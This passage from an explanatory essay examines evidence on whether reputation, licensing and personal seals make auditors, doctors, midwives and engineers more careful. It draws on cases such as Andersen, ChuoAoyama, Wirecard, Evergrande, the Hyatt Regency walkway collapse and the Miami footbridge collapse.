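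Andersen's trial was about shredding documents, so neither the conviction nor its reversal established how good the firm's audits had been. The criminal case also makes it hard to tell why clients left. Skinner and Srinivasan cite Barton (2005), who found that 95 percent of the switches away from Andersen came after the indictment. By then, even clients who thought highly of their auditors had to plan for the firm's collapse. Many clients followed their old audit team to its new firm, which they would be unlikely to do if they were leaving because of bad auditing.

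Share prices react faster than clients do, so they might show what investors thought before the indictment. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell over the three days after the firm admitted the shredding. The 284 clients lost an average of about $37 million each, or more than $10 billion in total. Clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost more than the rest, as one would expect if investors thought its work was the worst.

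However, Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, pointed out that other bad news arrived on the same days, including a sharp fall in oil prices. Suppose energy shares fall 5 percent and no others move. If energy companies make up 20 percent of one auditor's clients and 5 percent of its rivals', the first auditor's clients will lose 1 percent on average and the rivals' only 0.25 percent, although nobody's opinion of either auditor has changed. Nelson and colleagues found that oil prices and the different mix of industries together produced significantly larger losses for Andersen's clients, particularly those of its Houston office. Two other events in the Enron affair also gave little support to the idea that reputation caused the losses.

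The oil price casts the most doubt on the Houston comparison, which had seemed the most convincing part of the evidence. Other research in Skinner and Srinivasan's review still found losses among Andersen's clients, including some outside the United States, around Enron-related events. Reputation may well have mattered, but the $10 billion figure is not a reliable estimate of its effect.

### A scandal in a country with few lawsuits

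Japan offers a cleaner test of reputation because investors there hardly ever sued auditors, so when an auditor was disgraced, its clients lost almost none of the insurance that comes from investors being able to sue it. Kanebo, a large cosmetics company, overstated its profits by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years, leaving 14 poorly performing subsidiaries out of its accounts. Its auditor was ChuoAoyama, PwC's affiliate in Japan.

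Kanebo disclosed the fraud in October 2004. Prosecutors arrested four of ChuoAoyama's auditors in September 2005, and auditors from the firm pleaded guilty the following March. On 10 May 2006, Japan's financial regulator ordered the firm to stop auditing for July and August, a far harsher penalty than the modest fine the financial world had expected. PwC moved a small group of clients, including Sony and Toyota, to a new firm called Aarata and renamed the rest of ChuoAoyama Misuzu. In December another client, Nikko Cordial, turned out to have serious accounting irregularities, and in February 2007 PwC announced that Misuzu would close.

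Skinner and Srinivasan tracked which auditors more than 2,000 listed Japanese companies used during these events. The last two columns of the table show the share of clients that changed auditor, not counting moves from ChuoAoyama to Misuzu or Aarata.

| Year to March | Events | ChuoAoyama and Misuzu | Other large audit firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Kanebo discloses the fraud | 1.5% | 0.6% |
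| 2006 | Arrests of Kanebo executives and auditors | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 2007 | Suspension, then the second scandal | 23.7% | 1.2% |
| 2008 | Misuzu closes | 92.5% | 1.9% |

Most of the clients in the last row had to change auditors, but those that left in 2006 chose to. Skinner and Srinivasan give several reasons to think that these clients did not leave because they expected the firm to fail. The regulator had timed the suspension to fall after the season for annual reports, partners were not leaving, and no client left between the end of the suspension and the Nikko Cordial scandal. The clients were not following their old auditors either. Partners sign audit reports in Japan, and none of the companies that left the PwC group in 2006 had the same signing partner afterwards. By contrast, many of Misuzu's clients kept the same signing partner after it closed a year later.

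Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, while companies whose chairman or president was a major shareholder were less likely. This is roughly what we would expect if clients weighed investors' trust against the cost of changing auditors.

The evidence is weaker on whether the scandal alone would have driven clients away. ChuoAoyama had 471 listed clients in the year Kanebo disclosed the fraud and 469 a year later. Of the clients whose moves the researchers could date, only ten left in the months before the suspension. The suspension then made many clients look for another auditor anyway, which made leaving much easier, yet about two-thirds came back when the firm reopened. But most Japanese companies settle on an auditor before their annual meetings in June, and June 2006 was the first such season after the guilty pleas. Some clients might therefore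 have left that summer without a suspension, though nobody can say how many. Skinner and Srinivasan acknowledge that companies may have switched for reasons unrelated to audit quality.

The stock market's reaction was also unclear. On the days around 11 events in the scandal, shares in ChuoAoyama's clients did worse than the market by an average of 0.15 percent a day, which is barely distinguishable from zero. That would add up to about 5 percent over all 33 days, but only about 1 percent if the shares are compared with those of other auditors' clients. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, used fewer events and a different method, and concluded that the clients' shares had fallen significantly. Shares in other large auditors' clients also fell, though by less, so the scandal may have hurt trust in auditors generally.

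In the Japanese case, the auditor faced a regulator instead of lawsuits. The case shows that clients will leave a discredited auditor even if nobody can sue it, at least once the state has told them how bad the auditor is.

### KPMG and EY in Germany

German auditors could be sued, but the law capped damages at fairly low amounts. In 2002 a special investigation found that ComROAD, a young company on Germany's stock market for growth companies, had booked much of its revenue from invented sales through a sham firm in Asia. KPMG, its auditor since 1995, withdrew three years of clean opinions. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that shares in KPMG's other clients fell by 3 percent around these events, and by more where investors had more need for a good audit.

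KPMG also lost about twice as many clients in 2002 as in an average earlier year. Most were small, recently listed companies like ComROAD. They may have left because they needed a more credible auditor, but KPMG also had reason to drop clients that resembled ComROAD, which had just embarrassed it. The fall in share prices is therefore better evidence that KPMG's reputation mattered than the departures are.

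Eighteen years later EY had a similar embarrassment. It had audited the payments company Wirecard since 2009, and in June 2020 it refused to approve the latest financial statements because it could find no evidence for €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. Koch and Großeastroth (2022), in *Auswirkungen des Wirecard-Skandals auf die Reputation des Abschlussprüfers*, followed 90 of Germany's largest listed companies to see whether EY lost business.

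In one survey, 40 percent of executives said they would not hire EY for an audit in future. Yet EY lost none of these large clients in 2021. In 2022 it lost eight, a third of those it had, and gained none. Companies may have waited to see what investigators found, and choosing a new auditor can take most of a year. None of the eight had to change auditor in 2022, but rules limiting how long a company can keep the same firm would have forced six of them to change by 2024. The scandal may have brought those six changes forward by only about two years.

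Shareholders hardly reacted. An average of 3.2 percent of votes opposed EY's appointment before the Wirecard scandal and 2.6 percent afterwards. The eight companies that left EY had faced much more shareholder opposition to it since well before Wirecard failed, so the scandal may have prompted clients whose owners were already dissatisfied to leave. American investors seem to pay more attention to bad news about auditors. According to *Does the Business Press Inform Investors of the Value of Big 4* (2020), negative press coverage of a Big 4 firm is associated with more votes against it and falls in its clients' share prices.

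### PwC after Evergrande

PwC's losses in China look like the most dramatic case since Andersen of an auditor losing clients because of its reputation. The property developer Evergrande defaulted in 2021, and suspicion gradually turned to PwC, its auditor. In the first half of 2024, before regulators had announced a penalty, PwC's mainland firm lost clients that had paid it at least 561 million yuan the previous year, about two-thirds of its audit revenue from companies listed on mainland exchanges, as The Irish Times (2024) reported.

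However, they had told state-owned and listed companies to be "extremely cautious" about hiring auditors with recent fines, according to Insurance Journal. Beijing had also been urging state-owned companies to replace foreign auditors with local ones because it worried about data reaching foreign governments, according to The Bamboo Works' *PwC slapped with record fine in Evergrande case*. Some of the largest clients to leave, including China Life Insurance, were state-owned, so they may have been following their owner's advice rather than responding to a loss of trust among investors.

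In September 2024, China's finance ministry found that PwC had known of major misstatements in Evergrande's accounts. Fortune (2024) reported that the ministry suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months and closed its Guangzhou branch.

Share prices give better evidence of what investors thought. Lu, Sun and Huang found no significant reaction in the share prices of PwC's clients when Evergrande defaulted. As evidence of PwC's negligence emerged, its clients' shares fell further than those of other Big 4 clients, and shares in clients of the Guangzhou office, which had audited Evergrande, fell most. Share prices also became less responsive to the profits that PwC's clients reported, a sign that investors believed the figures less. A loss of insurance does not easily explain this, because it would lower the value of the shares without making the profits less believable. The researchers attribute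 the strong reaction to China's reliance on regulators instead of lawsuits to protect investors.

Investors in China seem to have waited for officials to confirm PwC's failure, much as ChuoAoyama's clients did. Clients and shareholders can rarely tell whether a failed company's auditor was careless or deceived, so an auditor's reputation may depend on inspectors or investigators to supply the facts.

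### Whether auditors take care beforehand

All of this evidence concerns what happens after a failure becomes public. Clients and investors punish an exposed auditor, sometimes severely, and auditors surely know it. But none of these researchers measured whether the prospect of punishment had made auditors check accounts more thoroughly before the scandals.

Both firms had plenty of warning before they collapsed. Andersen had run into trouble over three earlier clients. Chuo, the larger of the two firms that merged to form ChuoAoyama in 2000, had been responsible for failed audits at Yaohan Japan, Yamaichi Securities and Ashikaga Bank. If fear of losing a valuable reputation were enough to make auditors careful, both firms should have improved much earlier. But two firms are weak evidence, because studies of collapsed firms leave out the auditors that this fear did keep careful.

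Most audit failures also do far less damage to an auditor than Enron did to Arthur Andersen. Skinner and Srinivasan cite Lennox (1999), which found that clients generally did not drop their auditors after British audit failures between 1987 and 1994. Given that record, an auditor would expect to keep nearly all its clients after an ordinary mistake.

All the partners share the firm's name, which also weakens each one's incentive to protect it. Suppose a firm has 1,000 partners, each of whom would lose $3 million if it collapsed, and approving one client's doubtful accounts adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse. The expected cost is $3 million for the firm but only $3,000 for the partner in charge, who might lose $100,000 in pay if the client left. Most of the cost would fall on partners who had never met the client. In 2024, after some clients had left PwC, some of its partners in China and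 Hong Kong received only 50 to 60 percent of their target income, according to Insurance Journal's *China Evergrande's Liquidation Prompts Some PwC Partners to Weigh Shielding Assets* (2026). The partners interviewed said they had not worked directly on Evergrande.

The people who run a firm have more reason to protect its name. PwC sent senior auditors from Britain and the United States to overhaul ChuoAoyama, and it later gave up a large part of its Japanese business. KPMG announced that it would recheck the accounts of every client listed on the same market as ComROAD. These expensive decisions are the most direct evidence that reputation can make firms work harder. But PwC's team arrived in Japan 16 months after Kanebo disclosed the fraud, and KPMG acted only after ComROAD's accounts had been discredited.

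Former Andersen auditors may also have learned from its collapse. Those who lived through it became more sceptical and later outperformed their peers, according to BYU Marriott's *BYU Study*. They had worked under the same famous name before Enron, so living through the collapse seems to have taught them something that the risk of one had not. The better auditors may instead have been the ones who found new jobs in the profession.

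Andersen's fate should have frightened auditors at other firms. The auditors that took over its clients insisted on more conservative accounts, and American auditors missed fewer bankruptcies for a few years after 2002. But Congress also tightened the law in 2002, and the drop in missed bankruptcies did not last.

### Whether the market can afford another collapse

Clients can punish an auditor only if they can switch to another one. When Japan suspended ChuoAoyama, the regulator said it was not sure that every client would find a temporary replacement, and 99 listed companies went without an auditor during the two-month suspension. The law required them to have one, but the regulator does not seem to have enforced it. The Japanese accountants' institute discouraged other firms from taking ChuoAoyama's clients. This protected the market from disruption, but it also shielded ChuoAoyama from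 punishment.

When Misuzu closed, its staff and most of its clients moved to the remaining large firms. Of its 303 listed clients, only 49 are known to have chosen a smaller auditor. Andersen's collapse had reduced the number of large global firms from five to four. A multinational today may use one of the four as its auditor and two others for consulting that would compromise their independence if they audited it. If its auditor collapsed, only one large firm might be free to take over at once.

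Regulators know this, so their threats to close a large firm are less credible. Auditors may then care less about their reputations. Murase, Numata and Takeda, in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, found signs that auditors in Japan became less sensitive to reputation after Misuzu's collapse. Clients can leave a large firm more easily when the market has strong smaller firms. Several of the 34 Chinese companies that had dropped PwC by mid-2024 hired Chinese auditors such as ShineWing, according to Yicai Global's *EY, KPMG, and Chinese Auditors Take On Former PwC Clients in China*.

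A large firm can also suffer badly without closing. PwC's mainland firm reopened after its suspension, but its revenue fell by about 43 percent over two years, to 4.09 billion yuan in 2025. Regulators cannot control what a court might add to their penalties. Evergrande's liquidators are claiming 57 billion yuan ($8.5 billion) from PwC's Hong Kong and mainland firms and its international umbrella body, about 14 times the mainland firm's 2025 revenue. *PwC International Can't Exit Evergrande Case, HK Court Rules* (Liu and Luo, 2026) reported that a Hong Kong judge refused in August 2026 to remove the umbrella body from the case, although it argued that it had never provided any services to Evergrande.

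## Does a licence make its holder more diligent?

A reviewer who loses a licence has to stop practising, while one with a damaged reputation can still look for clients. Without a licence, an accountant cannot audit public companies and an engineer cannot seal drawings.

Licensing could improve reviewers' work through its entry standard, usually a degree and an exam, which may keep out weak candidates or teach reviewers something useful. The threat of losing the licence could also improve their work. Only the threat bears directly on diligence, because having passed an exam years ago gives a reviewer no reason to check a ledger twice. But nearly all the research concerns entry standards, and very little of it tests whether the threat changes how reviewers work.

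### A fifth year of study for accountants

American states used to require 120 semester hours of college, or about four years, to become a certified public accountant (CPA). Florida raised this to 150 hours in 1983, and every other state had followed by 2016. The profession's main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, said the 150-hour rule would improve the "overall quality of work performed by CPAs". A commission on accounting education had also expected more study to attract better students and strengthen their commitment to the profession. When the association's members voted in 1988, 84 percent were in favour. Existing members did not have to go back to college, so critics of licensing suspected them of shutting out competitors.

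Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, tested both views. States adopted the rule at different dates, so Barrios could use difference-in-differences to compare exam results by university from 1984 to 2004. After the rule took effect, about 15 percent fewer people took the exam for the first time. The number who failed all four parts in one sitting fell by 14 percent and the number who passed all four fell by 10 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the weak candidates who left would have failed anyway, but the strong ones would have become accountants. The strong candidates may have left because another year at college cost them more in lost pay.

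Earlier researchers relied on pass rates, which do not show this loss. At the average university, 3.75 candidates per sitting passed everything when the rule was not in force, and 2.87 did when it was. The pass rate was still slightly higher under the rule, at 17 percent instead of 16, because the number of weaker candidates had fallen by an even larger proportion.

Barrios then collected the online résumés of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states and compared those who had done the extra study with those who had not, among people of the same sex who had started work in the same year. Those subject to the rule were not promoted or made partner any sooner. They stayed with their employers and in public accounting for about as long as the others, and the job descriptions on their résumés were no better written. People with master's degrees were promoted faster, so the résumés do show at least some differences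 between accountants.

Promotion is a loose measure of diligence, since a firm may also promote people for bringing in clients. Barrios preferred it to measures of audit quality because those also reflect the client, the audit firm and the law, although promotion and audit quality were positively correlated across states. The sample was meant to detect differences of 10 to 25 percent, so the study could have missed a smaller improvement. Most states also left the required hours of accounting and business unchanged, so candidates could spend the extra year studying almost anything. The result is good evidence against this rule, but provides little evidence about whether more training in auditing would help.

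### Midwives and social workers

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwives a century ago. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examines deaths from pregnancy and childbirth between 1900 and 1940, when 22 states began to require midwives to hold a licence. Most women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife, so it was fairly clear whose work affected the result.

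Maternal deaths fell by 7 to 8 percent, or about 44 per 100,000 births, after a state introduced licensing for midwives. Midwives attended around 40 percent of births before the First World War. If they accounted for the whole change, deaths among their patients fell by roughly 18 percent. Before the laws, deaths had not been falling faster in these states than in others. Deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infection outside childbirth did not clearly change, so a general improvement in hygiene is less likely to explain the result.

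Of the 18 states with figures from before and after the law, eight required only that midwives receive basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even these laws reduced deaths by about 5 percent. Anderson and colleagues could not show that states requiring an exam or a diploma did better. A few simple lessons, such as washing hands and calling a doctor when a birth went wrong, may account for most of the benefit.

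The continuing threat of inspection and prosecution may also have helped. New York City required midwives to keep their homes and equipment open to inspection at all times, and a trainer in North Carolina warned midwives that they would be prosecuted for carrying out forbidden examinations. Deaths fell by about 9 percent in towns and cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly, but did not clearly fall in rural areas. However, the two estimates are too imprecise to establish that they differ, and strict enforcement also drives out people without a licence.

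Licensing social workers in American nursing homes seems to have achieved much less. Federal law requires homes with 121 or more beds to employ at least one full-time qualified social worker, who usually needs a state licence. *Occupational Licensing of Social Services and Nursing Home Quality* (Bowblis and Smith, 2021) uses regression discontinuity, comparing homes just above this threshold with homes just below it, which should otherwise be similar. Homes just above it had about 10 percent more qualified social workers but hardly more social services staff overall, because they replaced unlicensed workers with licensed ones.

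The homes did not provide measurably better care. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the two economists report that moving 10 percent of the work to licensed staff would cut a home's chance of a citation for poor social services by at most 0.2 percentage points. This rules out a large effect, at least on the failings that inspectors record. But nursing homes already have licensed nurses and regular inspections, so there was less room for another licence to improve care than there was among the early midwives, who had worked with no regulation at all.

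More recent laws licensing midwives who are not nurses have given women more choice of midwife instead of restricting it. Kiser (2024) found that when states began to issue these licences, home births rose by 20 to 30 percent, with little sign of any change in the health of mothers or babies.

### A campaigner's list of studies

The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, has published a table of 29 earlier findings on licensing and quality. Its verdicts, grouped by occupation, are as follows.

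| Occupation | Better quality | No effect | Mixed | Worse quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Health professions | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Estate agents and brokers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Accountants | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The Institute for Justice concludes that governments should repeal any licence they do not need to protect health and safety. Its table describes the results of Barrios and of Anderson and colleagues correctly. The table leaves out Bowblis and Smith, whose results would have supported the institute's argument. But it also leaves out Hotz and Xiao (2011), who found that state rules for child care improved quality while reducing the number of centres. Two of the "no effect" findings, on florists and tour guides, come from the institute's own research.

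Some entries are a poor guide to licensing itself. Anderson and colleagues describe one as a test of a rule on whether nurse practitioners who already hold a licence may prescribe certain drugs. It found no link between the rule and infant deaths, but nobody had entered or left the profession because of the rule.

The table contains less evidence about reviewers than its length suggests. It includes no engineers, and the three findings on accountants are based on careers, exam results and insurance premiums. None measured whether licensed accountants found more errors in a company's accounts.

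### How often medical boards act

The boards that issue licences defend them partly on the grounds that licence holders can be disciplined. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) says in *About Physician Discipline* that boards protect the public by disciplining doctors who practise unprofessionally, improperly or incompetently. Removing a dangerous doctor protects patients even if no other doctor becomes more careful, but discipline deters other doctors only if they believe they could be disciplined too.

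Most doctors are unlikely to face that. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Oshel and Steinbrook counted revocations, suspensions, restrictions and similar penalties for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants boards to be stricter. Boards imposed 0.81 of these penalties per 1,000 doctors a year, down from 0.92 in 2019–21. At the 2021–23 rate, fewer than 3 percent of doctors would receive one in a 35-year career, whereas nearly a third have already been sued for malpractice.

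The loss can be far larger than in a lawsuit, though, and malpractice insurance does not make up for a lost career. Suppose a licence is worth $3 million to a doctor in mid-career. If every serious penalty ended the career, the average expected loss would be about $2,400 a year. The true figure is lower because some penalties only restrict what a doctor may do. Extra diligence would avoid only part of this loss, since boards also punish misconduct unrelated to careful work.

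Complaints about careless work are common, however. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* counts 3,938 new cases among 65,005 licence holders, and more than half of them mainly alleged substandard care. Quality of care was also the leading cause of action against licence holders that year. Yet Oshel and Steinbrook found only 24 to 32 serious penalties a year for doctors in the state between 2021 and 2023. A careless doctor there is much more likely to have to answer the board's questions than to lose a licence.

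Medical boards penalise doctors at such different rates that researchers could test whether the threat of a penalty makes doctors more careful. Ohio's board imposed serious penalties at almost 11 times the rate of neighbouring Indiana's, and Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that Ohio's doctors are worse. If the threat works, patients should be safer in Ohio than in Indiana, after allowing for other differences between the states. Pennsylvania might offer a better test. Its main medical board imposed 84 serious penalties in 2017, 30 in 2021 and none in 2023. If that fall is real and not caused by late reporting, researchers could check whether injuries to patients rose as the threat faded.

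National rates for accountants and engineers are harder to find, because the data bank behind these figures covers only health care.

### Whether disciplined doctors improve

California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses* reports that many of the doctors that boards discipline have been in trouble before, and that boards punish similar offences very differently. These repeat cases cast some doubt on whether a penalty deters the doctor who receives it, but they do not show how those doctors would have behaved without the earlier penalty. Boards may also watch doctors more closely after a penalty and so catch more of their later offences.

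Washington's medical commission looked for a reliable way to predict which doctors would offend again. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* reports that little research existed and that boards had no national standard for handling such cases. The effect of remedial courses is also hard to measure. *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* describes how one provider tracked people in California who had passed its courses on ethics and professional conduct, to see whether they later faced public accusations that led to action by their regulator. The provider left out people who failed, which probably makes the courses look more effective than they are, and someone can avoid a public accusation without becoming any better at medicine.

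### Disciplined auditors in Taiwan

The most direct evidence on how disciplining auditors relates to their later work comes from Taiwan, where regulators can warn, reprimand, suspend or strike off the individual partners who sign audit reports. Common reasons for discipline have included too little audit evidence and no proof that anyone had counted the cash, but also missing or wrongly dated letters from management.

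*Audit Partner Disciplinary Actions and Financial Restatements* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers listed companies from 2000 to 2006, excluding those whose audits had led to the penalties. Each observation is one company's accounts for one year.

| Who audited the accounts | Observations | Later restated |
|---|---|---|
| Partners not yet disciplined | 724 | 2% |
| Partners already disciplined | 346 | 1% |
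| New partners who replaced disciplined ones | 449 | Under 0.5% |
| Partners with no link to a penalty | 5,247 | 1% |

Before the partners were disciplined, their other clients were more likely to restate their accounts than companies with no link to a penalty, so the failed audits were probably not isolated lapses. Afterwards, the partners' clients were no more likely to restate than other companies, and Chang and colleagues conclude that discipline improved the partners' work.

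That conclusion rests on very few cases. The rounded percentages imply at most five restatements after a penalty, and the adjusted difference between the two periods is only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The earlier group had 33 disciplined partners and the later one had 22, so some of the worst may have dropped out. Investigators in Taiwan have also searched the files of a suspect partner's other clients, which would uncover more old errors and make the earlier audits look worse.

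The evidence from the new partners is stronger. Their clients restated significantly less often than the disciplined partners' clients had, mainly where the new partner came from the same audit firm. The change of partner alone doesn't explain this, because restatements were more common after an ordinary change of partner within a firm. The new partners knew that a colleague had just been punished, and they would have been liable for any errors they left uncorrected. The firm may also have given them more help. Discipline seems to have improved the audits of these clients, perhaps more reliably than it improved the disciplined partners.

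Caution may explain some of the change in other countries. Chang and colleagues cite Bannister and Wiest (2001), who found that American auditors under investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission made their clients report lower profits, but stopped once the case was over. If the auditors' skill or habits had improved, the effect would have continued after the investigation.

### Undoing the 150-hour rule

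In 2025 and 2026, American states moved to relax the rule that Barrios studied. At least half are creating routes that let work experience replace some of the extra education, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*. These changes should bring more people into the profession, particularly from minority groups. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, found that the rule reduced entry 13 percent more among minority candidates than among others, apparently because of differences in family income and access to financial aid.

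Researchers can now run Barrios's test in reverse by checking whether accountants' work gets worse in states that relax the rule early compared with states that wait. They will need to account for when candidates choose to take the exam. The number of candidates rose by 21 percent in the year before the rule took effect, as people rushed to avoid it, and some may now wait until the easier route opens. Comparing individuals who choose different routes would also be misleading, because those who can afford a fifth year differ in other ways from those who cannot.

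The new accountants will start as junior staff, whose mistakes their seniors should catch. Some will eventually lead audits, probably in a decade or more, and researchers could then use the partner names on Form AP to link these accountants' training to restatements. Inspectors could learn something sooner if they recorded which route each member of an audit team had taken.

The change does not affect the boards' power to discipline existing accountants. It might still weaken the threat of discipline slightly, because a licence that is easier to get may earn its holder less, so losing it would cost less.

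## Does an engineer's seal prevent design failures?

An engineer's seal ties their licence to a particular document. An engineer who seals a set of drawings takes personal responsibility for their accuracy and completeness, according to NCEES, the national body of the state boards that license engineers. An American audit partner, by contrast, signs only the firm's name. Engineering is therefore a good profession in which to look for the effects of personal accountability, but most of the evidence comes from investigations of collapses and explosions.

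### What a seal certifies

To get a licence, an American engineer generally has to earn an accredited four-year degree, pass two exams and work for four years under a licensed engineer. The seal also certifies the engineer's role in the work. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, an engineer who seals a project's documents must be in "responsible charge" of the project. This means controlling the engineering decisions, by making them or by directing and supervising the people who do. An engineer who first sees the drawings when they are finished has not been in responsible charge, even if he or she checks them and finds nothing obviously wrong.

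Engineers call sealing work without real control or review "plan stamping". It is tempting because an unlicensed designer will pay for a seal that takes a minute to apply. Florida's board publishes its usual penalties for misconduct to give engineers notice, according to the Florida Administrative Code's *Disciplinary Guidelines; Range of Penalties; Aggravating and Mitigating Circumstances*. Penalties for the related offence of sealing work outside the engineer's competence range from a reprimand, a $1,000 fine and a year's probation to a $5,000 fine and loss of the licence, according to Ezekiel Enterprises' training course *Florida-Laws & Rules for Professional Engineers*. The fines are small, but an engineer who earns $120,000 a year from sealed work would lose roughly that much in a year's suspension.

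Plan stamping is also hard to catch, because a seal doesn't show how long the engineer spent on the drawings. In one recent Florida case, the state board said that a man without an engineering licence had forged hundreds of signatures in the name of his father, a licensed engineer who had died in 2018. ENR's *Florida Board* reports that the case began when someone noticed irregularities in the inspection reports. If forged signatures can pass that often, it must be even harder to detect that an engineer barely looked at the drawings before sealing them.

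### Engineers who do not need a licence

Wyoming passed the first American engineering licence law in 1907, and every state had one by 1950. Stuart Walesh, a licensed engineer who wants to end licensing exemptions, writes in *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (Machine Design, 2022) that companies began campaigning around 1940 to exempt their own engineers. Under an exemption, the employer is liable for harm caused by its engineers' mistakes, so the law relies on the threat of a lawsuit against the company instead of a threat to the engineer's licence.

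Most American engineers have no licence. In 2012, 31 percent of civil engineers had one, but only 9 percent of electrical and industrial engineers did (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018, *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*). Bridges, dams, roads and buildings generally need a seal, while cars, aircraft and factory equipment generally do not.

Gas, water and electricity companies fall in between, and experts disagree about which states exempt them. The NTSB counted 34 states in 2019, whereas the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) counted 16 with exemptions for public utilities, and 53 states and territories with some kind of exemption. Walesh names Arkansas as one of two states with no exemption, but the NTSB lists it among the states that exempt utilities. A comparison of accidents in exempt and non-exempt states could therefore depend on whose list was used.

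### Research on pay instead of failures

Hur and colleagues examined the pay and working hours of civil, electrical and industrial engineers from 2001 to 2012, but not the safety of their designs. They scored each state's licensing rules on education, experience, exams and continuing training, then compared engineers in the strictest states with those elsewhere.

Engineers in the strictest states earned about 2 percent more per hour. Adjusting for differences between engineers and between states reduced the gap to 0.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2.4 to +3.8 percent. They also worked about 1 percent longer, but after the same adjustments Hur and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from zero. In another test, pay was about 10 percent lower where states required a professional exam, but only Ohio and Arkansas changed that rule during the study period.

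These results are weak evidence of how much an engineer would lose if they lost their licence, because the researchers knew only which state's law applied to each engineer, not who held a licence. If strict rules raised licensed civil engineers' pay by 5 percent and did nothing for the rest, average pay in the profession would rise by only about 1.6 percent, an effect that could easily have gone undetected in this study. The average is also a poor guide to what a structural engineer whose whole business depends on sealing drawings would lose.

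Walesh concedes that nobody has yet produced data showing that licensing exemptions lead to injuries and deaths, though he believes someone could. He relies on engineering judgment and a list of disasters at organisations that did not have to put licensed engineers in charge, including the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The list is weak evidence because it contains only failures. If nine in ten engineers in an industry have no licence, about nine in ten of its disasters will involve unlicensed engineers even if licences make no difference.

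Accident investigations also can't show how many failures seals prevent, because nobody investigates when an engineer refuses to seal flawed drawings and the bridge built from the corrected ones stands. They can show in detail how an error got past someone who signed for it, and sometimes which missing check would have caught it.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, collapsed during a dance, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200. The fourth-floor walkway had hung directly above the second-floor one, and both depended on steel rods from the ceiling.

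In the original design, each rod ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, and a nut under each walkway's beam held that walkway up. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each rod with two shorter ones, which were easier to make and install. One would connect the ceiling to the upper walkway, and the other would hang the lower walkway from the upper one.

Suppose each walkway puts 10 tonnes on each hanging point. The table shows what each connection has to carry.

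| Connection | One continuous rod | Two shorter rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod to ceiling | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Upper walkway to the rod above | 10 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Lower walkway to its rod | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

With two rods instead of one, the lower walkway hangs from the upper walkway's beam rather than directly from the ceiling, so the nut under that beam has to hold up both walkways. Federal investigators at the National Bureau of Standards found that even the original connection would have had only about 60 percent of the strength required by the city's building code, and that the change reduced this to about 30 percent.

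The structural drawings carried the seal of Jack Gillum, the engineer of record. His firm reviewed the fabricator's drawings, which showed the two rods, and stamped them approved without anyone there calculating whether the new connection would hold. The firm expected the fabricator to design the connections, but the fabricator thought the one on the structural drawings was already finished. The engineers had another chance to check the design when part of the lobby roof fell during construction in 1979, but they did not find the problem.

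Missouri revoked the licences of Gillum and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, after a judge found them grossly negligent. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988 and rejected the argument that responsibility for the connection had passed to the fabricator. Prosecutors did not bring criminal charges.

The seal helped assign responsibility afterwards, but it did much less to make anyone do the calculation, which was simple and would have exposed the error. Two engineers lost their Missouri licences over it, a serious penalty, but they apparently never considered that they were taking a risk. The threat of a penalty can prevent a mistake that nobody suspects only by making engineers check more things routinely. Other engineers may have done so after 1981, but this case cannot show whether they did.

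### The reviewer of the Florida bridge

On 15 March 2018, a 174-foot span of an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a busy road, killing one bridge worker and five people in vehicles. The project had a second licensed engineer whose job was to find the first one's mistakes.

In *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the NTSB found that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the force on a joint at the north end of the span and overestimated the joint's strength. FIGG had also disregarded more reasonable estimates of the force from its own computer models. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in a suit for damages, so its investigators had no need to fit their findings to anyone's legal case.

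Florida required an independent review of a bridge this complex. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review, but in June 2016 the state's transport department told it to hire a separate firm. The engineering firm Louis Berger offered to do the work for $110,000, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned that a lower fee might mean less effort. A day later it agreed to do the review for $61,000, and in seven weeks instead of ten, with no change to the written scope of work.

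Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as a single structure, but did not analyse the stages of construction or the joints, one of which contained the fatal error. The engineer told investigators that analysing the joints had been suggested early on, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money for it. Louis Berger nevertheless submitted sealed letters certifying that the plans met all state and federal requirements, including the requirement to check the bridge at different stages of construction.

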